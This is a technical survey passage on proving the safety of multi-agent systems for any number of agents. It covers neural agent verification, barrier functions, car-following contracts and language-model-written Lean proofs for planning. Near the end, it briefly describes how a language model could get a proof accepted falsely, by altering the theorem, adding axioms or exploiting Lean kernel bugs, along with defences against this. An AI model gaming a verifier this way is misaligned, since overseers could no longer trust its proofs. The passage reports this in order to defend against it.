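If an existential property holds in a small system, it also holds in larger ones. For example, if two agents can survive in a colony of three, they can also survive in a colony of thirty, because the extra agents can copy one of the three. The method finds the smallest size n at which a real system simulates the abstract system for the required number of steps, and checks every size from m to n. If the property fails at size n, it fails at every size, because the system of size n can match anything a population of any size can do.

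The result may be an emergence threshold, a size such that the property holds in every system of that size or larger. It does not have to be the smallest such size. Unlike a cutoff, an emergence threshold does not depend on whether the property holds in smaller systems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015) introduced the idea for robots with programmed rules.

In the 2024 model, only existential properties can depend on a minimum number of agents. A universal property that holds in all large systems also holds in small ones, since large systems can reproduce everything they do.

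### How the tool checks a network

Kouvaros and colleagues use VenMAS, an existing tool for systems with a fixed number of neural agents. It translates the question of whether a certain run exists into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, describe the translation for a network unit that computes x = max(0, z), where z lies between l and u. It adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

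x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u·δ, x ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the constraints force x to equal z. If δ is 0, they force x to be 0 and z to be at most 0. The program therefore describes the network exactly, and a solver either finds a run of the required kind or proves that there is none.

### Three agents are enough for two to survive

The existential property in the experiment is that two agents can both be alive after k steps. The table shows whether it holds and how long the check took, with a limit of one hour:

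| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes, 0.09 s | no, 1.46 s | no, 5.49 s | no, 61.47 s |
| 3 | yes, 0.13 s | yes, 0.30 s | yes, 0.52 s | yes, 133.28 s |
| 4 | yes, 0.53 s | yes, 1.19 s | yes, 2.31 s | yes, 4.28 s |
| 5 | yes, 1.15 s | yes, 3.41 s | yes, 17.74 s | yes, 95.83 s |
| 6 | yes, 5.09 s | yes, 17.58 s | not finished | not finished |

For two steps, a system of two agents simulates the abstract system, so one check is enough for every size. For three to five steps, this takes three agents, so the emergence threshold is 3 and the rows for four to six agents are unnecessary. Kouvaros and colleagues include them to show how much computation it takes to check large colonies one by one.

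The threshold is easy to confirm by hand. With two agents, one must guard first, which leaves them with 1 and 4 points. The stronger one must guard next, which leaves both with 2. Whoever guards in the third step dies, and if neither guards, both die. Three agents can take turns:

| Step | Guard | Health of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | B | 2, 2, 4 |
| 3 | C | 3, 3, 2 |
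| 4 | A | 1, 4, 3 |
| 5 | B | 2, 2, 4 |

The health values after step 5 are the same as after step 2, so the three could continue like this forever if the network volunteers at 3 and 4 points.

An emergence threshold of 3 means only that a colony of three or more agents can survive if they make the right choices, so such a colony is not necessarily safe.

### Survival is never guaranteed

The universal property is that the named agents are alive after k steps in every run. Kouvaros and colleagues checked it for two and three named agents and for one to six steps. It fails after a single step because all the agents start as volunteers, and volunteers may rest. If they all rest, each loses 3 points and dies, however many agents there are.

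The checks of the abstract system generally took longer than the existential ones. With two named agents, they took 0.66 seconds for one step and 20.59 seconds for five. With three, they took 1.75 seconds and almost 37 minutes. With either number, the checks for three and six steps reached the one-hour limit, even though the answer is clear from the first step, because dead agents stay dead in a run where nobody ever guards.

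The property would fail with any weights, because the designers set the first percept to "volunteer" and wrote the rule that lets volunteers rest. Two agents also can't survive three steps with any network. The positive results do depend on the weights. For example, two agents can survive two steps only if the network outputs "volunteer" at 4 points.

The network is very easy to verify. Health can take only five values, so five evaluations cover everything the network can do. Its input includes no information about the other agents, so its output doesn't depend on how many there are. The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but it doesn't test the method on a network whose behaviour is hard to determine.

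Requiring volunteers to guard would not save the colony. All the agents would guard in the first step, which would leave each with 1 point. They would still be identical, so in the second step either all of them would guard or none would, and they would all die either way. The universal property would hold for one step and fail after two, in colonies of every size. To take turns, agents need some freedom of choice or some difference between them, but the template gives them all the same initial state.

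### Which fleets fit the model

Because agents can copy one another, the method cannot prove that two robots never charge together, unless no robot ever charges. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 cutoff method has the same limitation. Suppose a light in the shared environment shows whether the charging bay is free. Two waiting robots can see a green light and enter in the same step. The set of actions is {enter} whether one robot enters or two, so no part of the model can respond differently to the two cases.

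The method is better suited to dangers that concern each agent separately. For example, the property might be that no drone is in the air with an empty battery during the first ten steps, however many drones share a landing site. The drones can still affect one another, since the site might close whenever any drone reports a fault. But the model cannot include a rule that closes the site when the fifth drone lands, because that would require counting.

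The charging bay also differs from the model because its robots move one at a time. Such systems, which Kouvaros and colleagues name as future work, may be harder to handle. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) reports that a cutoff can always be found for programmed agents that all act together, but that some systems with other forms of communication have none. It also describes extensions of the older methods to fleets with several roles and to agents that join or leave during a run, but these extensions cover programmed agents, not neural ones.

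The time limit has a different cause. Akintunde and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether even one neural agent ever reaches a given state. Their agents act in environments described by real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible states.

The zero-one agent itself needs no time limit for safety properties, because any violation happens after finitely many steps and the second theorem then provides a real population in which it occurs. In the guarding game, two named agents and the zero-one agent have at most 5 · 5 · 31 = 775 combinations of health values and records. A program could search all of them to determine whether a safety property holds for every colony size and for unlimited time.

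It may become possible to verify larger networks too. Kouvaros reports that Venus, a tool for verifying single networks, could at first handle a few thousand nodes and four years later could handle millions. A fleet is harder to verify because the solver needs copies of the network for each agent as well as each step, and the zero-one agent needs a copy for every local state in its record.

### Work since 2024

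No direct successor that handles arbitrarily many neural agents seems to have appeared by late 2026. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the open challenges and ask when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

Other recent methods remove different limits but still fix the number of agents. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* allows properties without a time limit. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) handles large teams whose members act in turn. In one game, a standard model checker handled 23 agents, with about 100 million states, but ran out of memory at 24. The new method checked systems of more than 100 trained agents, but each result applies to one team size.

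In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied teams of five to seven drones that exchange messages. They replaced each drone's network with a decision tree, a series of simple tests that leads to an action. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal then used a model checker to estimate the probability that two given drones collide, with simulated flights to model the rest of the team, and added up the estimates for all pairs. For seven drones the total was 0.41%, below their limit of 1%.

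This total grows with the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. At 0.03% per pair, Farooq and Iqbal's example, the total is 0.84% for eight drones and 1.08% for nine. The bound therefore exceeds the limit for nine or more drones, even if no pair becomes more likely to collide.

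## Local safety conditions that do not depend on the number of agents

Unlike Farooq and Iqbal's bound, some safety proofs from control engineering do not weaken as agents are added. They require each agent to satisfy a condition on itself and the agents near it. If every agent does so, no collisions occur, regardless of the number of agents.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns a number to each state of a system. States with h ≥ 0 must all be safe, and the controller must never let h fall below zero. It achieves this by choosing only actions that satisfy

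ḣ + α·h ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, but at zero it may not fall at all. The condition implies that h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative if h(0) is not. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant for a system that moves continuously.

For two cars in one lane, with h equal to the gap minus 10 metres, the condition becomes

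follower's speed ≤ leader's speed + α·(gap − 10).

If α is 0.5 per second and the leader drives at 20 metres per second, the follower may drive at up to 30 metres per second when the gap is 30 metres, but only up to 20 metres per second when the gap is 10 metres.

A real car cannot change its speed instantly, so it may be unable to obey this rule. A function h counts as a barrier function only if, in every state where h ≥ 0, some action within the limits of the engine and brakes satisfies the condition.

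### From one pair to any number of robots

Suppose n round robots of radius r move on a factory floor and can start, stop and turn instantly. Robot i is at position pᵢ and chooses its velocity uᵢ. Each pair has the barrier function

hᵢⱼ = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² − (2r)²,

which is negative exactly when the two robots overlap. It changes at the rate 2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ), which depends on both velocities. To avoid having to negotiate, each robot takes responsibility for half of the condition:

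- robot i ensures that 2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·uᵢ ≥ −½α·hᵢⱼ
- robot j ensures that 2(pⱼ − pᵢ)·uⱼ ≥ −½α·hᵢⱼ

Adding the two lines gives the barrier condition for the pair. A robot with many neighbours must satisfy many such conditions, but standing still satisfies them all, because the left side is then zero and the right side is never positive. If no robots overlap at the start, none ever collide, for any n.

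Each robot also needs only local information. With a top speed of 1 metre per second, a radius of 0.5 metres and α = 1 per second, any two robots more than 4.3 metres apart satisfy their conditions whatever they do, so they can ignore each other. The proof does not guarantee progress, and the whole fleet could end up standing still.

### Learning a barrier function

It is much harder to find a barrier function by hand for drones or cars, which need time and space to stop. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained one network to compute h and another to choose actions. Both read an agent's own state and the states of the agents it can see, and merge the latter with a maximum, so they accept any number of neighbours. Qin and colleagues prove that no agent ever collides if three conditions hold for every agent:

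- h ≥ 0 in every starting situation;
- h < 0 in every collision;
- ḣ + α·h ≥ 0 whenever h ≥ 0.

The difficulty is that an agent's view can change abruptly. When another agent comes into range, the network gains an input, and h could jump from positive to negative without ever having fallen too fast. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) used a graph network with attention to handle changing neighbours, but its theorem covered only a given number of agents.

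### A theorem for populations of any size

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, proved that a single function can certify populations of every size. GCBF stands for graph control barrier function. The theorem applies to agents with identical dynamics and makes these assumptions:

- **Sensing radius.** Each agent observes everything within a distance R, which is greater than the safe distance 2r between two agents. R is also large enough that an agent can still avoid an obstacle when it first comes into view.
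- **Number of neighbours.** The function h reads the states of at most M agents, including the agent itself. M − 1 is the largest number of neighbours that fit within R without a collision.
- **Changes of neighbourhood.** An agent at distance R or more affects neither the value of h nor its gradient.
- **Control limits.** The policy satisfies the barrier condition for all agents at once, in every state, using only actions that their motors can produce.
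- **Start and safety.** Every agent starts with h ≥ 0, and no two agents can be in collision while h ≥ 0 for all of them.

Under these assumptions, no agent ever collides, for any n. The barrier condition keeps every h at or above zero while all neighbourhoods stay the same. Without a collision, a neighbourhood can change only when an agent crosses the distance R. An agent at that distance has no effect on h, so h does not jump. The proof repeats this argument from one change to the next.

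The limit on neighbours also keeps attention from becoming diluted as the fleet grows, because an agent's network never reads more than M entries.

### What the training enforces

The theorem is about a function that satisfies the barrier condition in every possible neighbourhood. Training enforces the condition only on samples. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues minimize

loss = η₁·Σ max(0, γ − ḣ − α·h) + Σ_safe max(0, γ − h) + Σ_unsafe max(0, γ + h) + η₂·Σ ‖u − u*‖.

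The first sum penalizes violations of the barrier condition, with a small margin γ of 0.02. The next two push h above zero in safe samples and below zero in unsafe ones. In the last sum, u is the policy's action, and u* is the action that, of all those satisfying the barrier condition, is closest to the action of a simple goal-seeking controller. The weights η₁ and η₂ balance the terms.

A sample counts as unsafe if it contains a collision, and as safe if the current policy avoids collisions for the next T steps, with T = 32 in most experiments. Other samples get no label. A state that leads to an unavoidable crash after 40 steps could therefore count as safe.

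Even a loss of zero would show only that the conditions hold on the sampled states. Qin and colleagues attribute the collisions in their tests mainly to this limitation. The assumption about changes of neighbourhood is also only approximately true of the trained network. Zhang and colleagues measured attention weights that approach zero near the distance R, but the formula for these weights never gives exactly zero. They acknowledge that it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that their trained networks always keep the system safe.

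### Tests with up to 1,024 agents

Zhang and colleagues trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024. With more than 1,000 agents, they report a safety rate above 80%, meaning that more than 80% of agents avoided every collision during a run of 4,096 steps. At a rate of 80%, about 205 of 1,024 agents collide, so the run violates a safety property in the sense used so far, which allows no collisions at all.

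The density of the crowd seems to matter more than its size. In two dimensions, Zhang and colleagues trained with eight agents in a 4 × 4 area with R = 0.5, so an agent at a random position had fewer than 0.4 others in range on average. With 1,024 agents in an 8 × 8 area, an agent had about 12 neighbours on average, and most of these neighbourhoods were unlike anything in the training data. They also tested 1,024 agents in a 32 × 32 area with 128 obstacles, where each agent had fewer than one neighbour on average. More than 98% of those agents reached their goals without a collision.

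Qin and colleagues also tested up to 1,024 agents and enlarged the area to keep the density similar. Their safety rate is the average share of time that agents spend free of collisions, so it isn't comparable with the rate for GCBF+.

Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, reduced what the networks have to learn by building in symmetry. If the whole scene is shifted, or turned around a vertical axis, their h keeps its value and the chosen action turns with the scene. The network therefore doesn't have to learn separately how to avoid a drone from the north and one from the east. They trained with eight drones in a cube of side 2 and tested in a cube of side 4 without obstacles:

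| Drones | Drones per unit of volume | Safety rate, 2023 method | Safety rate, GCBF+ | Safety rate with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 1 | 87.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| 512 | 8 | 31.6% | 77.8% | about 90% |

The density during training was also 1, so the drop at 512 drones again coincides with much more crowded neighbourhoods. Symmetry reduces collisions, but the result for every swarm size still assumes a valid barrier function. Bousias and colleagues also train their barrier function on samples.

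### Verifying a learned barrier function

In principle, one check could close the gap for every number of agents, because the limit M fixes the number of variables in the barrier condition regardless of n. But that number is very large. With R = 0.5 and r = 0.05, at least 84 other robots fit within an agent's range without touching. The rate ḣ depends on how those neighbours move, and their actions depend on their own neighbours, so the check has to include every robot within a distance of 2R. More than 300 robots fit there, each with a position and a velocity in the plane, so the condition has over 1,200 variables.

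Current verifiers work on much smaller systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions and calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the barrier function h, its gradient and the system's motion in each one. If the bounds prove that the barrier condition holds throughout a region, that region is verified. If they prove a violation, h is invalid. Otherwise the method splits the region along its longest edge and repeats the check on the pieces.

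The method proved all six test functions valid. The easiest took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an older solver that reasons about the exact formulas. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds. The hardest took 36 minutes and 3,026,098 regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 units. The easiest had a network of the same size and needed 1,432 regions. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the system as well as the network. Vertovec and colleagues name the size of the network and the number of state variables as the two main limits. Halving the range of each variable once divides a space with d variables into 2ᵈ regions, which is about 10³⁶¹ for 1,200 variables.

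For networks built from max(0, z) units, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the barrier function is valid, and an algorithm that can prove or refute that validity. Because the condition is exact, it does not reject valid functions as loose bounds can, but it does not reduce the number of variables.

### When it is enough to check pairs

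Although every collision involves two agents, verifying one pair does not guarantee safety with more agents, because a third may take up the room that the first two need to avoid each other.

Suppose three robots, each 1.2 metres long, are in a narrow aisle and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The middle robot stands still. The other two approach it from opposite sides at 1.4 metres per second, and each is 0.5 metres away from it. Any two of these robots could avoid each other:

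- An outer robot brakes while the middle one moves away from it. They close the gap by 1.4²/4 = 0.49 metres, which is just less than 0.5.
- The outer robots, if they were alone, would both brake and need 1.96 metres in total. They have 2.2 metres between them.

When all three robots are in the aisle, a collision is unavoidable. The outer robots still need 1.96 metres to stop, but the middle robot leaves them only 1 metre of free space and cannot move away from both.

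*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) presents a method called ReBAR-MA. For each pair of agents, the method computes a set containing every relative position from which the trained policies could cause a collision at the next step. If every position in this set is already a collision, two agents that start apart never collide. The computation allows the other agents to be in any possible state, so the result still holds when they interfere. If every pair passes, the whole team is safe indefinitely.

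The method works only for a fixed number of agents n, because each policy takes the states of all n agents as input. A proof for every n would need policies that respond to a limited number of neighbours.

Dong and colleagues applied the calculation to teams of up to ten agents. With ten agents, each of the 45 pairs took about 322 seconds, so running them one after another would take about four hours. These agents had not learned to avoid one another, so the test measured only computing time. In a separate test, two networks imitated a collision-avoidance algorithm, and the method could not prove them safe everywhere. Dong and colleagues then used the calculated positions in a check that runs during operation. The check takes about 1.4 milliseconds and warns if a collision is possible at the next step.

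### Correcting unsafe actions during operation

A run-time filter replaces the action that a policy proposes with the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition, rather than only issuing a warning. The safety proof then concerns the filter, so the policy can be any network. For the robots that stop instantly, the filter can always choose standing still, so a fleet of any size is safe.

No acceleration satisfies the filter's conditions for the middle robot in the aisle, because one requires it to accelerate to the left and another to the right. The filter's rules should therefore keep the robots out of this state, for example by requiring that any two robots' stopping distances add up to no more than the gap between them. If all robots brake, each stopping distance falls by exactly the distance its robot travels, and no gap shrinks by more than the combined distance its two robots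 travel. Braking therefore preserves the rule for all pairs at once, however many neighbours a robot has. The aisle example breaks the rule from the start, since an outer robot needs 0.98 metres to stop and has only 0.5. The drawback is that robots must keep larger distances, because the rule doesn't rely on any robot moving out of the way.

Zhang and colleagues tested several filters with hand-written barrier functions. A central filter that calculated all actions together became too slow beyond 32 agents. Filters that divided each pair's condition between the two agents could handle more agents. With cautious settings, however, many agents failed to reach their goals, and with bolder settings the required actions exceeded the control limits and safety declined. They also tested a filter by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) in which an agent brakes as hard as it can whenever no action satisfies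 all its conditions. Nearly all agents stayed safe, but few reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions happened because the simulation moved in discrete time steps, while the filter's safety proof assumes continuous control.

### Cars that can always brake

Traffic in lanes is easier because everyone drives in the same direction. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that any number of cars on any number of lanes never collide if each car keeps a contract with the one directly ahead. All cars can brake at a rate of at least b, and none can brake harder than B. A follower at position x_f with speed v_f is safely behind a leader at x_l with speed v_l if x_f < x_l and

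x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

The gap must be large enough for the follower to stop in time even if it brakes at the weakest rate, b, while the leader brakes at the strongest, B. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be more than 33.75 metres.

Cars also need time to react. If sensor data can be up to ε seconds old and a car can accelerate at up to A, the controller lets it choose its acceleration freely only if the gap exceeds the required minimum by a further

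(A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v_f).

With A = 2 and ε = 1, this adds 43.4 metres, so a car at that speed may accelerate only if the gap is more than 77.15 metres. Otherwise it must brake at a rate of at least b, or stay still if it has already stopped. A car may always brake and never has to speed up to make room for the one behind, so its obligations cannot conflict.

Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that two cars following these rules never collide. The step to any number of cars relies on the fact that safe distances add up along a lane. If car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3, then

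x₁ + v₁²/(2b) < x₂ + v₂²/(2B) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2b) < x₃ + v₃²/(2B),

so car 1 is safely behind car 3 as well. The middle step holds because B is at least as large as b. A car may enter a lane only if it is then safely behind the car ahead of it and the car behind is safely behind it. With this rule, the proof also covers cars that join, leave and change lanes at any time.

The guarantee holds for straight lanes, accurate sensors and brakes that take effect immediately. Every car must also know which car is directly ahead and follow the contract. Loos and colleagues list inaccurate sensors, curved lanes and sensors that update at different times as future work.

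### Networks that keep a proved contract

The highway proof does not specify how a car chooses among its permitted accelerations, so a neural network can make the choice. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, transfer safety proofs to such networks. They start with a controller proved safe in logic, derive from it a condition on the network's outputs, and check that condition with a network verifier. The original proof, including its guarantee for unlimited time, then applies to any network that passes.

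For the highway, the condition would require the network to brake at a rate between b and B whenever the car is moving and the gap is too small for a free choice. A network that controls one car needs only the gap, the car's own speed and the leader's speed as inputs, so a verifier would have to check a single network over a three-dimensional region. If all cars used that network, one successful check would cover every number of cars. The region's boundary depends on the squares of the speeds, so a verifier that accepts only linear inequalities cannot represent it exactly. It could instead check a slightly larger region with flat faces, which is sound but may reject a safe network.

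The contract makes this possible by reducing each car's part in the traffic to three numbers. A network that reads camera images instead would have to be correct for every image such a situation can produce, and the contract does not describe those images.

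## Writing the policy as a program and proving it for every instance

If a language model writes the policy as an ordinary program, the model itself is not part of the policy. A proof for every problem size then only has to cover the program, and nobody needs to analyse the model's weights. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) do this for planning domains in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, where the language model also writes the proof.

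### One language for the program and the proof

Stein and colleagues use Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. A user can write a program in Lean, state a theorem about it and supply a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the proof, so an unreliable language model can write it, as in the earlier search for invariants.

The procedure has five steps:

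1. A converter, which is a conventional Python program, translates the domain into Lean from PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Each object becomes a whole number and each relation becomes a function that returns true or false. Each action becomes a pair of functions, one for when the action is legal and one for the state it leads to.
2. A person writes down in Lean which starting states and goals are valid.
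3. The language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, receives a strategy in outline and turns it into a program called "solve". The program takes a starting state and a goal and returns a complete list of actions.
4. Lean checks that the program is well formed, and a separate tool checks the plans it produces for six small problems. If anything fails, the model sees the error and revises the program.
5. The model writes a proof that the program is complete, again revising it after errors.

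The completeness theorem is that, for every valid starting state s and goal g, each action in solve(s, g) is legal when it is executed, and the final state satisfies g. The theorem covers any number of objects because each state contains its own list of them.

### A program for collecting spanners

In Spanner, a domain from a 2023 planning competition, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate. Spanners lie along the path, and all the loose nuts are at the gate. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. The man cannot walk back, so if he leaves a spanner behind, he may not have enough to tighten every nut.

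The conditions for a valid instance include the following:

- the path never loops;
- there are at least as many spanners as nuts;
- all nuts are loose at the start, and the goal is to tighten them all.

The model's program has two main stages. The first goes along the path and picks up every usable spanner at each location. The second tightens each nut with a usable spanner the man is carrying.

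One instance in the paper has two spanners, two nuts and three stretches of path. The man walks to the first location, picks up a spanner, walks to the second, picks up the other, walks to the gate and tightens both nuts, which makes seven actions. In general, the plan has one action for each spanner, each nut and each stretch of path.

### Where induction enters

A proof by induction establishes a statement for the smallest case and then shows that if it holds for one size, it also holds for the next. It suits this program because the program handles a list by dealing with the first item and then calling itself on the rest. A proof needs three inductions of this kind:

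- **Over the objects at one location.** Once the program has gone through the list, the man carries every usable spanner that was there. This is trivial for an empty list. For a longer one, the program deals with the first object, and the claim for the shorter list covers the others.
- **Over the path.** The program has a step budget equal to the number of objects in the instance, and each walk uses up one step. A path without loops has fewer stretches than there are objects, so the man reaches the gate before the budget runs out.
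- **Over the nuts.** The man always carries at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts. This holds when he arrives at the gate, and each tightening lowers both numbers by one.

The last claim is an inductive invariant of the program's second stage, and the theorem depends on it. The program skips a nut if it finds no usable spanner, so without the invariant it could return a legal plan that doesn't reach the goal.

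The step budget also ensures that the program's recursion ends, which Lean normally requires before it accepts a definition, so no separate termination test, such as Sieve, is needed.

The proof must also connect the stages. A general lemma states that plan A followed by plan B is legal exactly when A is legal from the starting state and B is legal from the state where A ends. The lemma is proved by induction on the length of A. Stein and colleagues generate it automatically, along with many simpler lemmas, such as one stating that walking never changes what the man carries.

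### Results in thirteen domains

The method produced a program and an accepted proof in 12 of 13 domains. The table shows some of them. Declarations are the definitions, lemmas and theorems the model wrote, and exchanges are the number of times it answered a request while working on the proof.

| Domain | Declarations in program | Declarations in proof | Exchanges for proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
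| Heavy | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 min |
| Logistics | 16 | 46 | 3 | 20 min |
| Miconic | 7 | 27 | 11 | 25 min |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 42 | 24 | 30 min |
| Goldminer | 16 | 71 | 36 | 47 min |
| Spanner | 9 | 46 | 36 | 49 min |
| Rovers | 17 | 66 | 45 | 54 min |
| Transport | not reported | no proof | not reported | no proof |

The successful runs took just over five hours in total. Writing the programs was easier than proving them. In ten domains the first version solved all six test problems, and in the other three the second version did.

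For seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and needed two to four exchanges. For the other six, it replied that a complete proof was too complex to give in one answer. Stein and colleagues then asked for an outline of the necessary lemmas. They added these to Lean one at a time, and the model repaired only the one that failed. This worked for all six domains except Transport.

The Transport program may still be correct. It solved every problem in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 competition, and researchers had already proved by hand that earlier Python programs for Transport and all the other domains except Rovers were complete.

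These results go well beyond earlier automatic proofs, such as those by Cui and colleagues for abstractions of simple tasks. In *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa had used another proof assistant, Isabelle, for a single domain, Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers to their floors. Their proof gives each passenger a score:

- 5 if waiting on a floor where the lift is not;
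- 4 if waiting where the lift is;
- 3 if in the lift at the wrong floor;
- 2 if in the lift at the right floor;
- 1 if delivered.

Until everyone has arrived, some action always lowers the total score. With p passengers, the total starts at 5p or less and ends at p, so a lift that always takes such an action finishes within 4p actions. A person had to name a suitable action for each case and guide Isabelle through the proof. Stein and colleagues' model wrote a program and a proof for Miconic in 25 minutes.

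However, Stein and colleagues took the strategies from earlier work, checked them and corrected them where necessary, so the model did not have to discover them. They also left out a domain called Beluga, because language models struggle to find a general plan for it, and two others, because it is hard to specify which of their instances are solvable.

### Adding a safety property

The completeness theorem guarantees that actions are legal and the goal is satisfied, but not that the policy is safe. A designer can express some safety rules as conditions for legal actions. For example, if a robot may enter the charging bay only when the bay is empty, no legal plan puts two robots in it.

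A limit of eight blocks on the table is harder to express because it involves counting, and the converter accepts only simple combinations of facts. The user could instead add a clause to the theorem requiring every state along the plan to have at most eight blocks on the table. The proof would then need an invariant for that number, like the one described earlier for clearing a block.

### What people still have to trust

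Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written. Whether that theorem describes the real problem depends on the converter, the conditions for valid instances and the invariants.

Stein and colleagues argue on paper, not in Lean, that the converter preserves the meaning of the PDDL domain. If the converter dropped a condition from an action, the proof could be valid for a plan that is illegal in the original domain. But they only have to make the argument once, because the converter treats every domain the same way.

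People also supply invariants, for example that every nut is always either loose or tightened. The model has to prove that each action preserves them, and the theorem assumes that they hold at the start. A wrong invariant either makes this proof fail or excludes some starting states from the guarantee. Cui and colleagues' method lacks this safeguard.

A language model may also get a proof accepted without proving the intended theorem, for example by changing the theorem or adding a convenient axiom. Stein and colleagues reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, check that the theorem has exactly the required wording, and allow only Lean's standard axioms. They then rebuild everything from scratch and run a separate checker. Such precautions are necessary, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows. It found that an older version of Lean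 had accepted at least three of the claimed proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only because of a bug.

The kernel has had bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that wrote the planning proofs. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, although the bug did not affect Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another bug, which could get past that tool. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, published a timeline that begins with a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more kernel bugs that AI systems had helped find.

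The two July bugs required specially crafted code, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger them. A model trained to get proofs accepted might still find such code. Users can reduce this risk by rechecking proofs with a corrected kernel and an independent checker, which did not have the second July bug.

### Proofs about the wrong set of instances

Mistakes in the conditions for valid instances are harder to notice. If the conditions are too broad and include an unsolvable problem, the theorem is false and can't be proved. If they are too narrow, the proof succeeds but doesn't cover some of the problems the program will be run on. In the extreme case, two conditions contradict each other, so no instance is valid and every program is provably complete.

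In *Verifinsta*, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026) show that such mistakes happen in practice. Their tool checks whether a planning problem meets the formal description of its domain. They tested it on nine domains and 1,688 problems from the 2023 competition, using descriptions they had written for an earlier paper.

At first, the tool rejected 127 of the 188 problems in Childsnack, the sandwich domain. Most of these rejections came from a mistake in the description, which required as many portions of bread and filling as sandwiches, but the program that generated the problems supplied one portion of each per child.

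A proof based on the faulty description could have certified a bad program. Suppose there are ten children and up to twelve sandwiches. The description gives twelve portions of bread, so a program that begins by making all twelve sandwiches is provably correct. In a real problem with ten portions, that program runs out of bread. Stein and colleagues' study uses different descriptions, but people also wrote those by studying problem generators and examples.

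After Grundke and colleagues corrected the Childsnack description, the tool accepted 1,560 problems, rejected 13 and reached no answer for 115. Some of the rejected problems contained mistakes of their own. In one, the starting state marked a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

An operator could run a similar check on each new problem before using a certified program. For a fixed domain, the check can run in polynomial time, but a general-purpose tool may still be too slow. The smallest Spanner problem for which such a tool returned no answer had 76 spanners, 42 nuts and 38 locations. Simpler checks written for one domain could probably handle much larger problems.

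### Readable policies without a proof for every size

A readable policy is easier to prove correct, but being readable doesn't guarantee that it works on larger problems. Drexler and colleagues call their language model's rules "proven" once the rules pass an exhaustive check on the training tasks. For each task, their tool follows every move that the rules allow. If it finds a loop, or a state before the goal in which no rule applies, the model revises the rules. The process took from one round, in the simplest domains, to 329 in Floortile, where the final policy still failed the check on 3 of 100 training tasks.

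Passing this check can reveal little about how a policy will perform on larger tasks. In Driverlog, a domain in which drivers use trucks to deliver packages, the policy passed the check on all 100 training tasks and solved all 100 validation tasks in single runs, but it solved only 60 of 100 larger test tasks.

Drexler and colleagues traced the failure to the features, which can measure the shortest distance between any driver and any driver's destination but cannot match each driver to the right destination. If two drivers are at each other's destinations, the distance is zero although both are in the wrong place. Drexler and colleagues suggest that future work replace the held-out tests with proofs for whole families of tasks.

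Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go!*, compute the best policy for one or a few small instances of a system that involves chance, combine the decisions into a single decision tree, and apply the tree to larger instances. The tree's values were close to the best possible in 13 of 21 cases. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about sharing forks, the tree still ensured that someone eats when there were 34 philosophers, too many for the exact method to handle within an hour.

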